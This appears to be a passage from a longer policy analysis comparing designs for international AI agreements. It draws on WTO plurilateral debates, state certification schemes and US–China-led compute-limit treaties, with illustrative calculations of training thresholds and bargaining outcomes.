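Agreements in Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty bind only the members that accept them, but Article X:9 allows ministers to add an agreement to the annex "exclusively by consensus", so a single member can block one. In March 2026 India alone stopped 129 of the WTO's 166 members from adding an agreement that would simplify procedures for foreign investors.

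Kanth summarised India's case, made in a paper the previous December. India's legal argument was that members had removed investment from the agenda in 2004 and never reversed that decision. It added that Article X:9 covers only trade agreements, and an investment agreement is not one. India also said members had never used the article to add an agreement, since the existing plurilateral agreements came from the Uruguay Round. It regarded the consensus rule as a safeguard that keeps such agreements exceptional.

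India also argued that a single undertaking provides bargaining power because it allows trade-offs across sectors. If some members can settle the subjects they care about separately, they can "cherry-pick" and leave developing countries' long-standing demands aside. In India's view, this creates a trading system with several tiers, in which negotiators and WTO staff spend their time on a subgroup's priorities.

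The worked example shows why this could happen. Suppose N can get four of its six points from a separate standards agreement with other rich states. Bringing in S would then add only two points, while contributing to the compute fund would still lose N four. N would no longer contribute to the fund, even though the separate agreement placed no duty on S.

Aggarwal and colleagues, writing for a policy institute in New Delhi, replied that India was losing influence by staying out. They argued that when large economies agree on rules, businesses tend to follow them everywhere, and countries outside "simply lose the ability to shape them". They also pointed out that 91 developing countries supported the investment agreement, so India's veto had blocked many of the states such vetoes are said to protect. In Policy Circle's *WTO e-commerce deal leaves India with hard choices*, the economist Jadhav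 Chakradhar and the planning official Jayanti Mala Nayak took India's concern about rules written by others more seriously, but they too wanted India to take part early enough to influence the rules.

A broader reply is that blocking one agreement does not bring states back to the universal talks. Dimitropoulos (2025), in *Digital Plurilateralism in International Economic Law*, argued that plurilateral agreements on digital trade had included emerging economies more than preferential trade deals had. India itself has pursued preferential deals with the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also wants a permanent WTO settlement on public food stocks that is not linked to other subjects, arguing that members have already promised one. India's argument about bargaining power is logically sound, but the veto preserves that power only for a universal bargain that members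 have so far failed to reach.

India has since left some room for compromise. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said members were discussing "guardrails and legal safeguards" for plurilateral agreements, as quoted in The Tribune's *India refuses to back IFD Agreement at WTO MC14*.

### How much protection a veto gives

Article X:9 of the WTO agreement, which requires consensus to add a plurilateral agreement, is exceptionally hard to change. Argentina, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all proposed easier ways to add these agreements. Two-thirds of members can send an amendment to governments for approval, but Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, found that an amendment to Article X:9 would take effect only if every member accepted it. Three-quarters of members cannot reach the same result by reinterpreting the treaty, because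 the treaty forbids interpretations that undermine the amendment rules.

Legal protection is worth less to a state that cannot use it. Finger noted that when the Uruguay Round began, 20 of the 65 developing countries in the trade system had no delegation in Geneva, and most of the others had three people or fewer. A member has to be present to block consensus, so these governments could easily miss the chance. Powerful states can also use pressure from outside the formal rules to obtain a consensus on lopsided terms, according to *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2003).

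India is the world's sixth-largest economy, so its lone refusal is little evidence of how much pressure a small state could withstand. The African Group and the group of least-developed countries nevertheless defend the consensus rule, according to Naidu, even though 27 least-developed countries support the investment agreement that India used the rule to block. Their position is consistent if they value the veto as insurance against future agreements they oppose.

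### Kelsey's objection to going around the veto

India's veto could not stop a group from applying an agreement among its own members. At the same conference, 66 governments announced that they would apply among themselves an electronic commerce agreement that had failed to win consensus. Jane Kelsey, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Auckland, objected in *The backdoor strategy to adopt plurilateral agreements in the WTO* (2026) that the governments were presenting it as a WTO agreement when it was not one.

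The agreement takes effect after 45 governments have deposited their acceptances with the WTO's director-general, and the WTO secretariat would then administer it. Kelsey's legal complaint was that the director-general has no authority to do this for an agreement outside the WTO, and that helping one group of members breaches the staff's duty of independence. If governments can use the WTO's name and staff without consensus, she wrote, they have no reason to seek it, and the most powerful members will decide which subjects receive new rules.

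Kelsey was less concerned about treaties that are openly separate from the WTO, which limits her disagreement with the agreement's defenders. Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, reported from the conference that adopting the agreement outside the WTO would have been relatively uncontroversial. Naidu confirmed that governments may conclude and apply a plurilateral agreement outside the WTO without amending the WTO's founding treaty. In Policy Circle, Chakradhar and Nayak wrote that the interim arrangement avoids paralysis and creates no rights or duties for non-members.

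Neither reply answers the complaint about staff. In discussing a similar US proposal, Naidu acknowledged that using WTO bodies to service such an agreement raises questions about their authority. The replies also leave open who will set the agenda. Even if an agreement places no obligations on outsiders, the main economies may stop negotiating on the subjects that matter to those outsiders.

### What a package for AI would need

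India and Kelsey were arguing about trade, and their legal points apply only partly to AI. A group of states can make an AI treaty without anyone else's consent unless it wants to use the name, staff or dispute procedures of an existing organisation. The argument about lost bargaining power applies more directly, because rich states could also agree on AI standards among themselves before poorer states get anything in return.

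In AI diplomacy, prominent supporters of universal membership are not necessarily asking for a single package. The UN's AI dialogue imposes no duties. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization aims for both halves of the bargain between N and S, common standards and wider access to AI, but official summaries mention no obligation to provide one in exchange for the other. For now, the case for a binding AI package rests largely on an analogy with trade.

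The analogy depends on poor states having something that rich states want. If N valued S's adoption of the common test at +3 instead of +6, the package would leave N with −1, so N would refuse to pay for the fund. Negotiating as a bloc would help poor states only if their combined adoption raised N's benefit faster than the cost of the fund. That might happen if developers in N would otherwise face a rival standard across a whole region.

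A state with no large data centres adds little to a compute limit at first by signing, though its signature could later stop developers from moving there to escape the rules. Compute thresholds also need regular revision, and a rule like Article X:2 would let any one member block a revision. Drafters could bind every state to the same package when it joins and let a large majority update the technical limits, but weak states would then lose part of the veto that makes the package attractive to them.

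## The case for agreements that willing states join first

Supporters of open opt-in agreements see the veto as the main weakness of a single package. If twelve states write a treaty for themselves, a thirteenth can decline to join but cannot stop them. For example, 66 governments went ahead with the electronic commerce agreement in March 2026 rather than wait any longer for full consensus. They had finished the text in 2024, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business group.

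A package can also delay rules that its members have already agreed on. In 1998 WTO members adopted principles for licensing accountants, but the principles never took effect because members had made them conditional on the success of the wider trade talks. Hoekman and Sabel (2020) use this example in *Plurilateral Cooperation in a Multilateral Trade Order* to argue for what they call open plurilateral agreements. They also doubt that the 1994 package served rich countries well. It bound developing countries to codes that many had never signed, which arguably helped turn them against negotiating on new subjects.

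Hoekman and Sabel argue for opt-in agreements on regulatory practices because a government may benefit from adopting a good practice regardless of what others do. It therefore has less need to bargain than it does over tariffs, where governments usually want something in return for a cut and negotiators link subjects to provide it. If an agreement on one practice fails, cooperation on other subjects can continue.

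### Learning, revision and the cost of compliance

Members of an opt-in agreement can try out rules before most states have to decide on them. In the invented AI agreement, the twelve founders would begin testing models before release. After a year, their regulators would know how long the tests take, how many specialists are needed and which faults the tests miss. Hoekman and Sabel want members to review one another's policies continually and decide together whether to adapt them.

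This kind of review depends on experts who share methods and standards of evidence. The World Customs Organization brought national customs administrations together, and negotiators of the Trade Facilitation Agreement could refer to standards that such bodies had already written. Investment officials had no equivalent organisation, and Hoekman and Sabel linked this to a shortage of research on what an investment agreement would achieve. AI has part of this foundation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint subcommittee on AI.

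A small group can also revise its rules more easily. When a compute threshold becomes outdated, twelve like-minded governments should be able to agree on a new figure sooner than thirty with different interests. That advantage shrinks as more states join, so an open agreement may need to let a majority update the rules.

States that wait to join can see what compliance costs. A government considering the AI agreement three years after it began could examine the founders' budgets, whereas many developing countries accepted the WTO agreements before anyone had estimated the expense. If all the founders are rich, however, their budgets may be a poor guide to the cost of building a testing service from nothing. Hoekman and Sabel acknowledged that some governments may find it hard to determine the return on applying a proposed rule.

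### Ten conditions for keeping an agreement open

Governments outside an agreement have reasons to care about it, because they may want to join later and their companies may have to follow its rules when selling to members. Hoekman and Sabel therefore proposed a code of conduct for plurilateral agreements at the WTO. Each participating government would write the code into its schedule, the list of commitments it makes to other WTO members. No other member could block this, because governments may always add commitments. Some WTO members had already used the same method for rules on telecommunications.

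| Condition | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Membership is voluntary, and members do not press others to join later | Strong states coercing weaker ones |
| Benefits extend to states that have not joined | Members using the agreement to shut out other countries' trade |
| Any WTO member may join later under a written procedure | An open agreement turning into a closed club |
| Newcomers face terms no stricter than the founders', allowing for later changes to the rules | Founders raising the price of entry |
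| Members give reasons when they reject an applicant | Unexplained political refusals |
| Members help states that want to join but cannot yet meet the requirements | Openness that only well-resourced states can use |
| Members consider a stepwise timetable for states that must build capacity | States having to finish every reform before entry |
| Members publish their measures, report annually and let outsiders observe the body that oversees the agreement | Companies abroad learning of new rules too late |
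| Outsiders can seek consultations if members break these promises | Promises that outsiders cannot invoke |
| The text specifies whether WTO dispute procedures apply, how closely arbitrators may review a decision and who may serve | Trade arbitrators overruling regulators by default |

The fourth condition is more favorable to applicants than the WTO's own entry rule, under which each applicant must negotiate its terms. The Council of Europe's AI convention would fail the third condition, because outsiders need an invitation that every party supports. Even Hoekman and Sabel's version does not guarantee entry, because members can still reject an applicant if they explain why.

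The conditions on help and timetables replace the lighter obligations that the WTO often gives developing countries. Hoekman and Sabel argued that partial compliance would defeat the purpose of a common regulatory standard, so they preferred to help a state meet it in full. Other members would have little reason to accept the results of an AI test that omitted half the steps.

In the earlier example, rich state N gained 6 points from the standards duty and poor state S lost 2. If help is worth as much to S as N gives up to provide it, N can leave both better off by giving S help worth between 2 and 6 points, without a separate compute fund. But once N has an agreement with other rich states, S's entry gives N only 2 more points. That is no more than S loses, so N has no reason to give enough help to bring S in. The sixth condition protects S only if members must provide the help even when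 they gain little from it.

### Who receives the benefits

Founders must also decide whether outsiders share the benefits. Under a critical-mass agreement, members extend the benefits to every country, but only once enough of the market has joined. The main example is the Information Technology Agreement, which cut tariffs on technology products. Under a members-only agreement, such as the one on government procurement, outsiders have no right to the benefits. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* points out that a members-only agreement requires the approval of the WTO's whole membership.

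Suppose a group of states abolishes duties on AI servers from every country. If companies inside the group supply 90 per cent of its server imports, outsiders get a tenth of the benefit, which members may tolerate. If those companies supply only half, the other half goes to countries that have offered nothing in return. Hoekman and Sabel concluded that critical-mass agreements work only when participants capture most of the gains, so the agreements must cover enough products as well as enough countries. Talks on a similar agreement for environmental goods were still unfinished when they wrote.

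Members lose little by sharing a common testing method with outsiders, but outsiders can free-ride on members' compute limits. Some proposals for such limits therefore include a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agreement whose members would restrict outsiders' access to high-end hardware and could receive technical support in managing their AI systems.

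### When domestic rules treat outsiders differently

In *Re-Examining Plurilateral Approaches*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Chelliah and Ng (2026) argued that this choice matters less for regulation. Their reason was that governments put the agreed rules into domestic law, which then applies to companies from every country. They made an exception for market access, where governments can favour fellow members.

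Their argument holds for the content of many AI rules. If twelve states require the same test before a model goes on sale, developers from other states face the same requirement as local ones. They also benefit from learning one rule instead of twelve.

The case for letting willing states join first fails when governments accept proof of compliance from some countries but not others. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and ten members recognise one another's certificates. A developer based in a member country pays for one test. If all ten members insist on testing an outsider's model themselves, its developer pays $2 million to meet the same rule. Hoekman and Sabel therefore counted mutual recognition among the benefits that only participants receive, and they warned that countries without adequate regulators could not take part.

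Members could close much of the gap by accepting any test from an approved laboratory, wherever the developer is based. The outsider would then pay a member's laboratory $200,000, though it would also have to trust a foreign tester with its model. Two international networks of accreditation bodies, IAF and ILAC, already support mutual recognition, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that governments and industry still have to extend this system to AI. Membership matters in that system too, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, checks whether each state's accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement.

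Governments must also agree on what a certificate covers. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) observes that the same system can count as low risk in one country and high risk in another. A light check done in the first country may therefore be worthless in the second. The paper proposes a machine-readable label that reports bias, energy use and the origin of training data in comparable form, but each government would still decide whether to accept that evidence.

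Countries are already treated unequally in data protection. By 2020 the European Union had recognised New Zealand's privacy safeguards as adequate but not Australia's, and Hoekman and Sabel criticised the EU's criteria as unclear. An AI agreement could create similar divisions even if each member's law had the same wording for all companies. Most of the compute benefits that members could offer, such as chips or time on a shared cluster, are forms of access, and Chelliah and Ng accept that governments can discriminate in granting access.

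### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would make access depend on how a state regulates AI. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave each state to supervise its own companies. The plan excludes military and intelligence systems and concentrates on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. Together with the shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, it sets out these steps:

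1. A few states found the organisation and agree on minimum standards and a way of judging whether a state meets them.
2. Each state passes the necessary laws, which might require licences or model evaluations, and its own regulator enforces them.
3. The organisation assesses the state's laws and their enforcement, and certifies the state if both meet the standards.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to them.
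5. After a period of notice, the organisation can make these bans a condition of keeping the certificate.

Enforcing sanctions normally requires states to act together, but each government would like to keep trading and leave enforcement to others. The proposal's last step addresses this problem by putting such a government's own access to certified markets at risk. States would then need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

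Civil aviation uses a version of this method. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK air safety list* (2025) bans every airline certified by Afghanistan's authorities, because the ban depends on who supervised the airline. A drawback of applying this to AI is that a careful developer in a state with a weak regulator would lose access along with its careless competitors.

An AI organisation could borrow from financial regulation to make the choice between certification and exclusion less stark. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, puts some states with deficient systems on a "grey list". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains that these states have committed to fix the problems within agreed periods and accept closer monitoring in the meantime. The AI organisation could give new applicants a similar period before any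 ban took effect.

Trager and colleagues had practical reasons for certifying states. Governments with leading AI companies would not have to open those companies to international inspectors, who might carry away trade secrets or dangerous technology. States without enough inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which they expected to make participation cheap for developing countries. They also wanted states with and without frontier AI on the organisation's board.

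The import ban looks harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airport official can identify an Afghan airline, but a customs officer cannot easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that global supply chains can make AI products nearly impossible for regulators to assess if they cannot rely on one another's standards. The ban would probably work better for AI services and chips than for ordinary goods.

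The proposal also departs from Hoekman and Sabel's first two conditions. Membership would be voluntary in law, but the bans would put heavy pressure on outsiders and deny them benefits. Trager and colleagues accepted that pressure as the way to enlarge a small group. They added that the option of starting small might help produce a broad agreement, because hesitant states would know the others could proceed without them. India fears losing bargaining power in this way.

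### Optional modules and proposals for trade rules

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore chose a milder form of flexibility in their Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020. According to Hoekman and Sabel, the three governments designed it so that any interested country could join, and divided it into modules that signatories can opt into or out of. A government that objects to one module therefore does not have to reject the whole agreement. Chelliah and Ng reported in May 2026 that new members were under review.

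In the invented AI agreement, this design would let a state accept incident reporting at once and consider testing later. Drafters could protect the bargain between N and S by putting the standards duty and the compute fund in one module, so that neither state could take the benefit without accepting the burden. Modules work best when they separate duties that can stand alone and keep linked benefits and burdens together.

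Businesses are asking governments to bring AI into plurilateral trade rules. In *What next for plurilateral trade agreements?* (2026), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) called for a second electronic commerce agreement covering AI in commerce and data flows. It also wants governments to expand the Information Technology Agreement to products introduced since 2015. Another ICC paper, *Adopting AI for trade*, seeks lower duties and fewer regulatory barriers for goods and services that support AI, and a strong role for business in shaping the rules. The ICC's *Compact for Trade, Growth and Jobs* (2025) had already urged governments to open a formal WTO negotiating round that would include plurilateral agreements.

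The ICC represents companies that would profit from these changes, so its support is weak evidence of their wider value. It does favour open accession and technical assistance for developing countries. But its proposals would mainly remove obstacles to commerce, whereas an agreement on AI safety would have to add some. The two aims could conflict. If the Information Technology Agreement abolished duties on AI hardware for every WTO member, governments could no longer offer lower duties as a reward for joining a compute agreement.

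### The danger of rival blocs

Opt-in agreements may multiply until states face several incompatible sets of rules. By 2020, Singapore had one digital agreement with Chile and New Zealand and another with Australia, and was negotiating a third with South Korea. Hoekman and Sabel attributed these separate agreements to differences in what even like-minded countries were ready to accept. AI diplomacy involves deeper disagreements, and the Council of Europe convention and China's WAICO have almost no signatories in common, which suggests that blocs may already be forming.

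*The WTO and the Rise of Plurilateralism* (2018), by the political scientist Robert Basedow, looks to the European Union for lessons. EU governments have long practised "differentiated integration", in which some members adopt common rules before others or without them. The Schengen Agreement shows how an early group can become the core of a wider system. Five states signed it in 1985, outside European Community law, to remove checks at their shared borders. Most other members eventually joined, and the EU brought the arrangement into its own law in 1999, though Ireland stayed out.

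The comparison applies only partly to AI. Members outside Schengen still belonged to the same union, with a common market, court and parliament. Today, the EU treaties require a group of member states that goes ahead to remain open to the others and respect their rights, and the Court of Justice can enforce those requirements. The convention and WAICO have no common court, and their leading supporters compete for influence over AI. Hoekman and Sabel's code could supply some of the missing rules, but only among governments willing to adopt it.

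The best reply, as with India's veto, is that blocking an open agreement can lead to narrower deals instead of a universal one. Chelliah and Ng contrasted plurilateral agreements with recent US-led bilateral deals that contain no general rules or institutions. They cited Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who called multilateral agreement "Plan A" and plurilateral agreements "Plan B". One published text that any state can join should cause less fragmentation than a collection of private deals.

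That reply is less convincing if two large groups each write such a text, because a state could join both only if their duties were compatible. If the agreements also included import bans, each certifying organisation could exclude goods from states that only the other had approved. The pressure that makes Trager and colleagues' proposal attractive with one organisation would then divide the market.

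Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on a small common core first. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) suggests a treaty limited to preventing global catastrophes from AI. It would include a system for overseeing the most advanced AI development, basic safety requirements and a procedure for responding to crises. It would omit human rights and other values on which states disagree, and willing members could add optional protocols later. However, the proposal would give governments a veto over the basic ethical standards, so a single state could still hold up the core on which the optional protocols depend.

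## The case for starting with the states that control frontier AI and chips

Drafters can also avoid a veto by starting with the few governments that control the technology and bringing in other states later. An open opt-in agreement instead begins with whichever states are willing. If none of the twelve founders in the invented agreement had a frontier developer or a large data centre, they could still write a good testing method, but their limit on training runs would restrict almost nobody.

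### Where the chips and developers are

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Germany, Japan and France, long-standing leaders in scientific computing, had only marginal shares. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

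Even fewer companies make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, partly because of US export controls.

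China is much closer to the United States in model quality. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The two countries also account for nearly all the estimated computation behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, as charted on *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. A group could therefore start with the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands to control the supply of chips, but it would also need China to restrain the leading developers.

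### Allies or rivals

A core group of allies can agree on a common testing method that saves their developers money whether or not China joins. They can also protect a shared supply chain, as members of the US-led Pax Silica initiative aim to do. Governments with similar laws and some trust in one another's regulators should find both tasks easier.

An agreement to stop a race must include the closest rivals, because each will restrain itself only if the other does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rough estimates of how long different groups could hold back AI development. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple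 of years.

On those figures, adding China makes the pause about four times as long. Adding only allies whose developers are behind China's would not lengthen it, since the Chinese company would still catch up in six months. The estimates are uncertain, and a narrow gap in test scores does not convert directly into months, but if the aim is to slow the frontier, China should clearly join before those allies.

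### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit organisation. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if developers build it before they know how to control it. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. It has four main groups of duties:

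- **Training.** Members ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval.
- **Chips in use.** Within 120 days, members move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.
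- **Chip production.** Members let inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, and stop production wherever tracking is impossible.
- **Research.** Members prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

The limits on training and on unmonitored chips work together. An H100 running at half its top speed in a low-precision format performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would therefore need

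10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the level that requires approval. Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, about two years. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could train a modest model but would find a prohibited one impractical.

Better algorithms would undermine this calculation, as they would any fixed compute threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of about five chips after one year and about two chips after two years. This is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Smaller clusters also affect which states need to join, because a few governments can supervise the largest data centres but not every small cluster in the world.

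The proposed limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. People could still run such models, but developers would need a special exemption to train new ones on that scale. A government that thinks the danger of extinction is remote would have little reason to accept this limit, whichever states were in the core.

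### What the draft offers other states

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the treaty. The council acts by consensus, so each has a veto. It appoints the head of the technical body, can overrule that body's decisions, and can amend the treaty without the consent of treaty members outside the council. Those members may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council does not have to adopt their proposals. In return, council members pay the regular budget.

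For every other state, this is a single package, and two governments can change its contents, contrary to the default rule on amendments. Leaving would be difficult because a state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

The council's veto also limits the draft's control over the United States and China. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, but the council has to approve it by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, while a smaller member could not. Scher and colleagues rely partly on other checks, including continuous monitoring at declared sites, whistleblowers and each government's own intelligence services.

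States that stay outside would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest members could withdraw this access too. If credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The same applies to members that break the rules and to states that have left.

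Taiwan makes most of the chips, but its diplomatic status complicates treaty membership. The draft's commentary suggests following Taiwan's practice on nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States. It could make a similar commitment on chips without forcing China to recognise it as a state.

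### From two states to many

Scher and colleagues also describe six stages by which governments might reach such a treaty. They call the sequence a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

1. The US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also open talks with other interested governments.
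2. The two governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. Other states can begin making voluntary disclosures in the same format.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are being used, while more countries make safety commitments.
4. Governments conclude the formal agreement and put its measures into practice.
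5. Members use the pause to work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. If that work succeeds, they develop superintelligence under continuing safeguards.

The first three stages resemble an opt-in arrangement, with small voluntary steps and room for others to join. The fourth is a package: states that had only shared information would have to decide whether to accept chip inspections, research bans and the council's authority together. The US–China talks on an incident channel resemble part of the second stage, but a warning system requires governments to give up far less than a ban on training does, so its success would be weak evidence that they would go further.

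### Audits or a shared laboratory

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold if they pass audits. Public AI safety institutes would examine the models during development, and if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, a government would have to pause the project. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models.

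The review says the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. It makes national governments ultimately responsible for enforcing a pause, so the two countries would have to trust each other to stop their own developers. Safety institutes may also be able to examine sensitive models only in their own countries, so other members would have to accept their results. Such mutual recognition is much harder between rivals than between allies, but the review suggests that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion.

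The review leaves the choice of threshold to the safety institutes. The earlier proposals it compares range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100s could reach the lowest figure in less than a day but would need about 20 years to reach the highest. A treaty with the highest threshold could therefore begin with the few countries that host the largest developers, while one with the lowest would cover small clusters almost anywhere.

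Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a stricter division of roles. A single international laboratory would have the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, and every member would ban all other training runs above a threshold. They suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. They wanted as many states as possible to join the ban, but only experts chosen by the laboratory would take part in the research. The laboratory would choose them for their expertise after security checks, while trying to represent many countries.

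This division would let a state accept the ban and share in the laboratory's discoveries without gaining access to dangerous models. The ban might have little effect at first on a country with no large training runs, but that country would give up the option of building its own frontier model later. Its benefits would depend on the laboratory producing something useful and releasing it after safety checks. The same gap between immediate duties and later benefits weakened the Uruguay Round bargain for developing countries.

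Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the process starting with national bans in the United States and a small group of countries that oversee most advanced AI development. Those bans would lead to a treaty whose members would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would agree to any of this. The conditional treaty leaves out MAGIC's central feature, an exemption from the rules for an international research institute.

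### The proposal for a democratic standards body

AI executives suggested a core of allies at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged governments not to "splinter" in their approach to AI. AI companies have a commercial reason to want common rules.

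The Brookings commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) set two conditions for accepting the offer. Governments and civil society would have to help write the standards, and members would have to enforce them. It cited two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank safety. It also called for the standards to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, including whether smaller developers can obtain computing power.

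These conditions would turn an industry plan for compatible products into a form of public regulation. They would not slow a race with China, because members could require Chinese developers to meet the standards before selling in their markets but could not see what those developers trained in China. The body's value therefore depends on whether its main purpose is to improve commercial AI in democratic countries or to limit the most dangerous development worldwide.

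| Proposal | First members | Main commitment | Position of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Halt to large training runs and related research | May join the whole package; lose access to chips if they refuse |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Must include the United States and China | Audits above a threshold, with power to pause | Trade and shared benefits encourage them to join |
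| Hausenloy and colleagues | United States and a small group of AI powers | Ban on advanced development outside one laboratory | Share the benefits but have limited access to the research |
| Hassabis's G7 proposal | United States, with other democracies | Common standards, not yet specified | Role undefined for states that are not democracies |

### Exclusion and control over chips

The founders of any core group get the first chance to write the rules, and the two-member council would let them keep that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects which countries lead in AI, and that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change. They expect other powerful states to seek seats. Their argument is reasonable for technical limits, which may need quick decisions, but the council can also change its own structure and the treaty's purposes without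 other members' approval. Drafters could keep the speed and reduce the unfairness by limiting the council to technical updates and giving all members a vote on other changes.

States outside the core may also suspect that safety is a pretext for controlling their access to chips. China has particular reason to suspect this of an allied core, because the United States already restricts China's chip purchases. The draft treaty addresses part of this concern by making China a joint leader and presuming approval for chip sales between members. However, every transfer of chipmaking equipment requires the council's consensus, even when both buyer and seller are in member states.

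The United States could therefore continue to block sales of advanced lithography machines to China, but China could also block new machines for factories in Taiwan or the United States, which it cannot do now. Each government would gain power over the other's future chip supply, and Washington would find it hard to grant China that power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. China would also have to accept limits, while the United States would keep far more computing power for running existing models.

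Other countries also matter because chips pass through them. Trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI. The data cannot prove where each chip went, but they suggest that a core group of states would need cooperation from countries with few frontier developers to track hardware. Those countries could ask for something in return, such as computing time or a vote on the tracking rules.

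### Whether the leading states would agree

A plan built around the United States fails if the United States refuses to join. Stanford HAI reports that US federal policy has shifted towards deregulation, which makes binding global limits less likely. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They hope leaders will change their minds as they learn more about the risk, and want an agreement text ready if that happens.

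The United States could accept a US-led standards body more easily because it would keep the leading role and American companies already support the idea. But if it agreed to common product standards, it would not necessarily agree to inspections or a cap on training. Governments that start with allies because the politics are easier may therefore write standards without getting any closer to an agreement with China.

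Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought treaties of this kind were out of reach for now because the major powers are competing and treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. They preferred a network in which different states join different institutions, beginning with non-binding agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which compares their proposal with others, replies that measures such as incident reporting and security audits can begin now and build support for a treaty. That makes the early steps worthwhile even if no treaty follows, but it does not show that the United States and China would eventually sign one.

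### Whether the core would ever widen

Founders may have little reason to share power once their agreement works. An allied core that admits only democracies cannot bring in China without dropping that condition. A US–China core could admit every country as an ordinary member and still keep the others off the council, since either founder could veto a third seat. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that the leading states should credibly promise at the outset that all nations can take part. A promise in the treaty text would be more credible than a declaration, particularly if it set a date or a measurable test for adding seats to the council.

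The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, gives states with nuclear weapons a different status from the rest, yet 191 parties have joined. This suggests that most states will accept unequal terms when they value the security and technology on offer. However, India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, so the precedent is weaker for a treaty meant to prevent even one state from building superintelligence.

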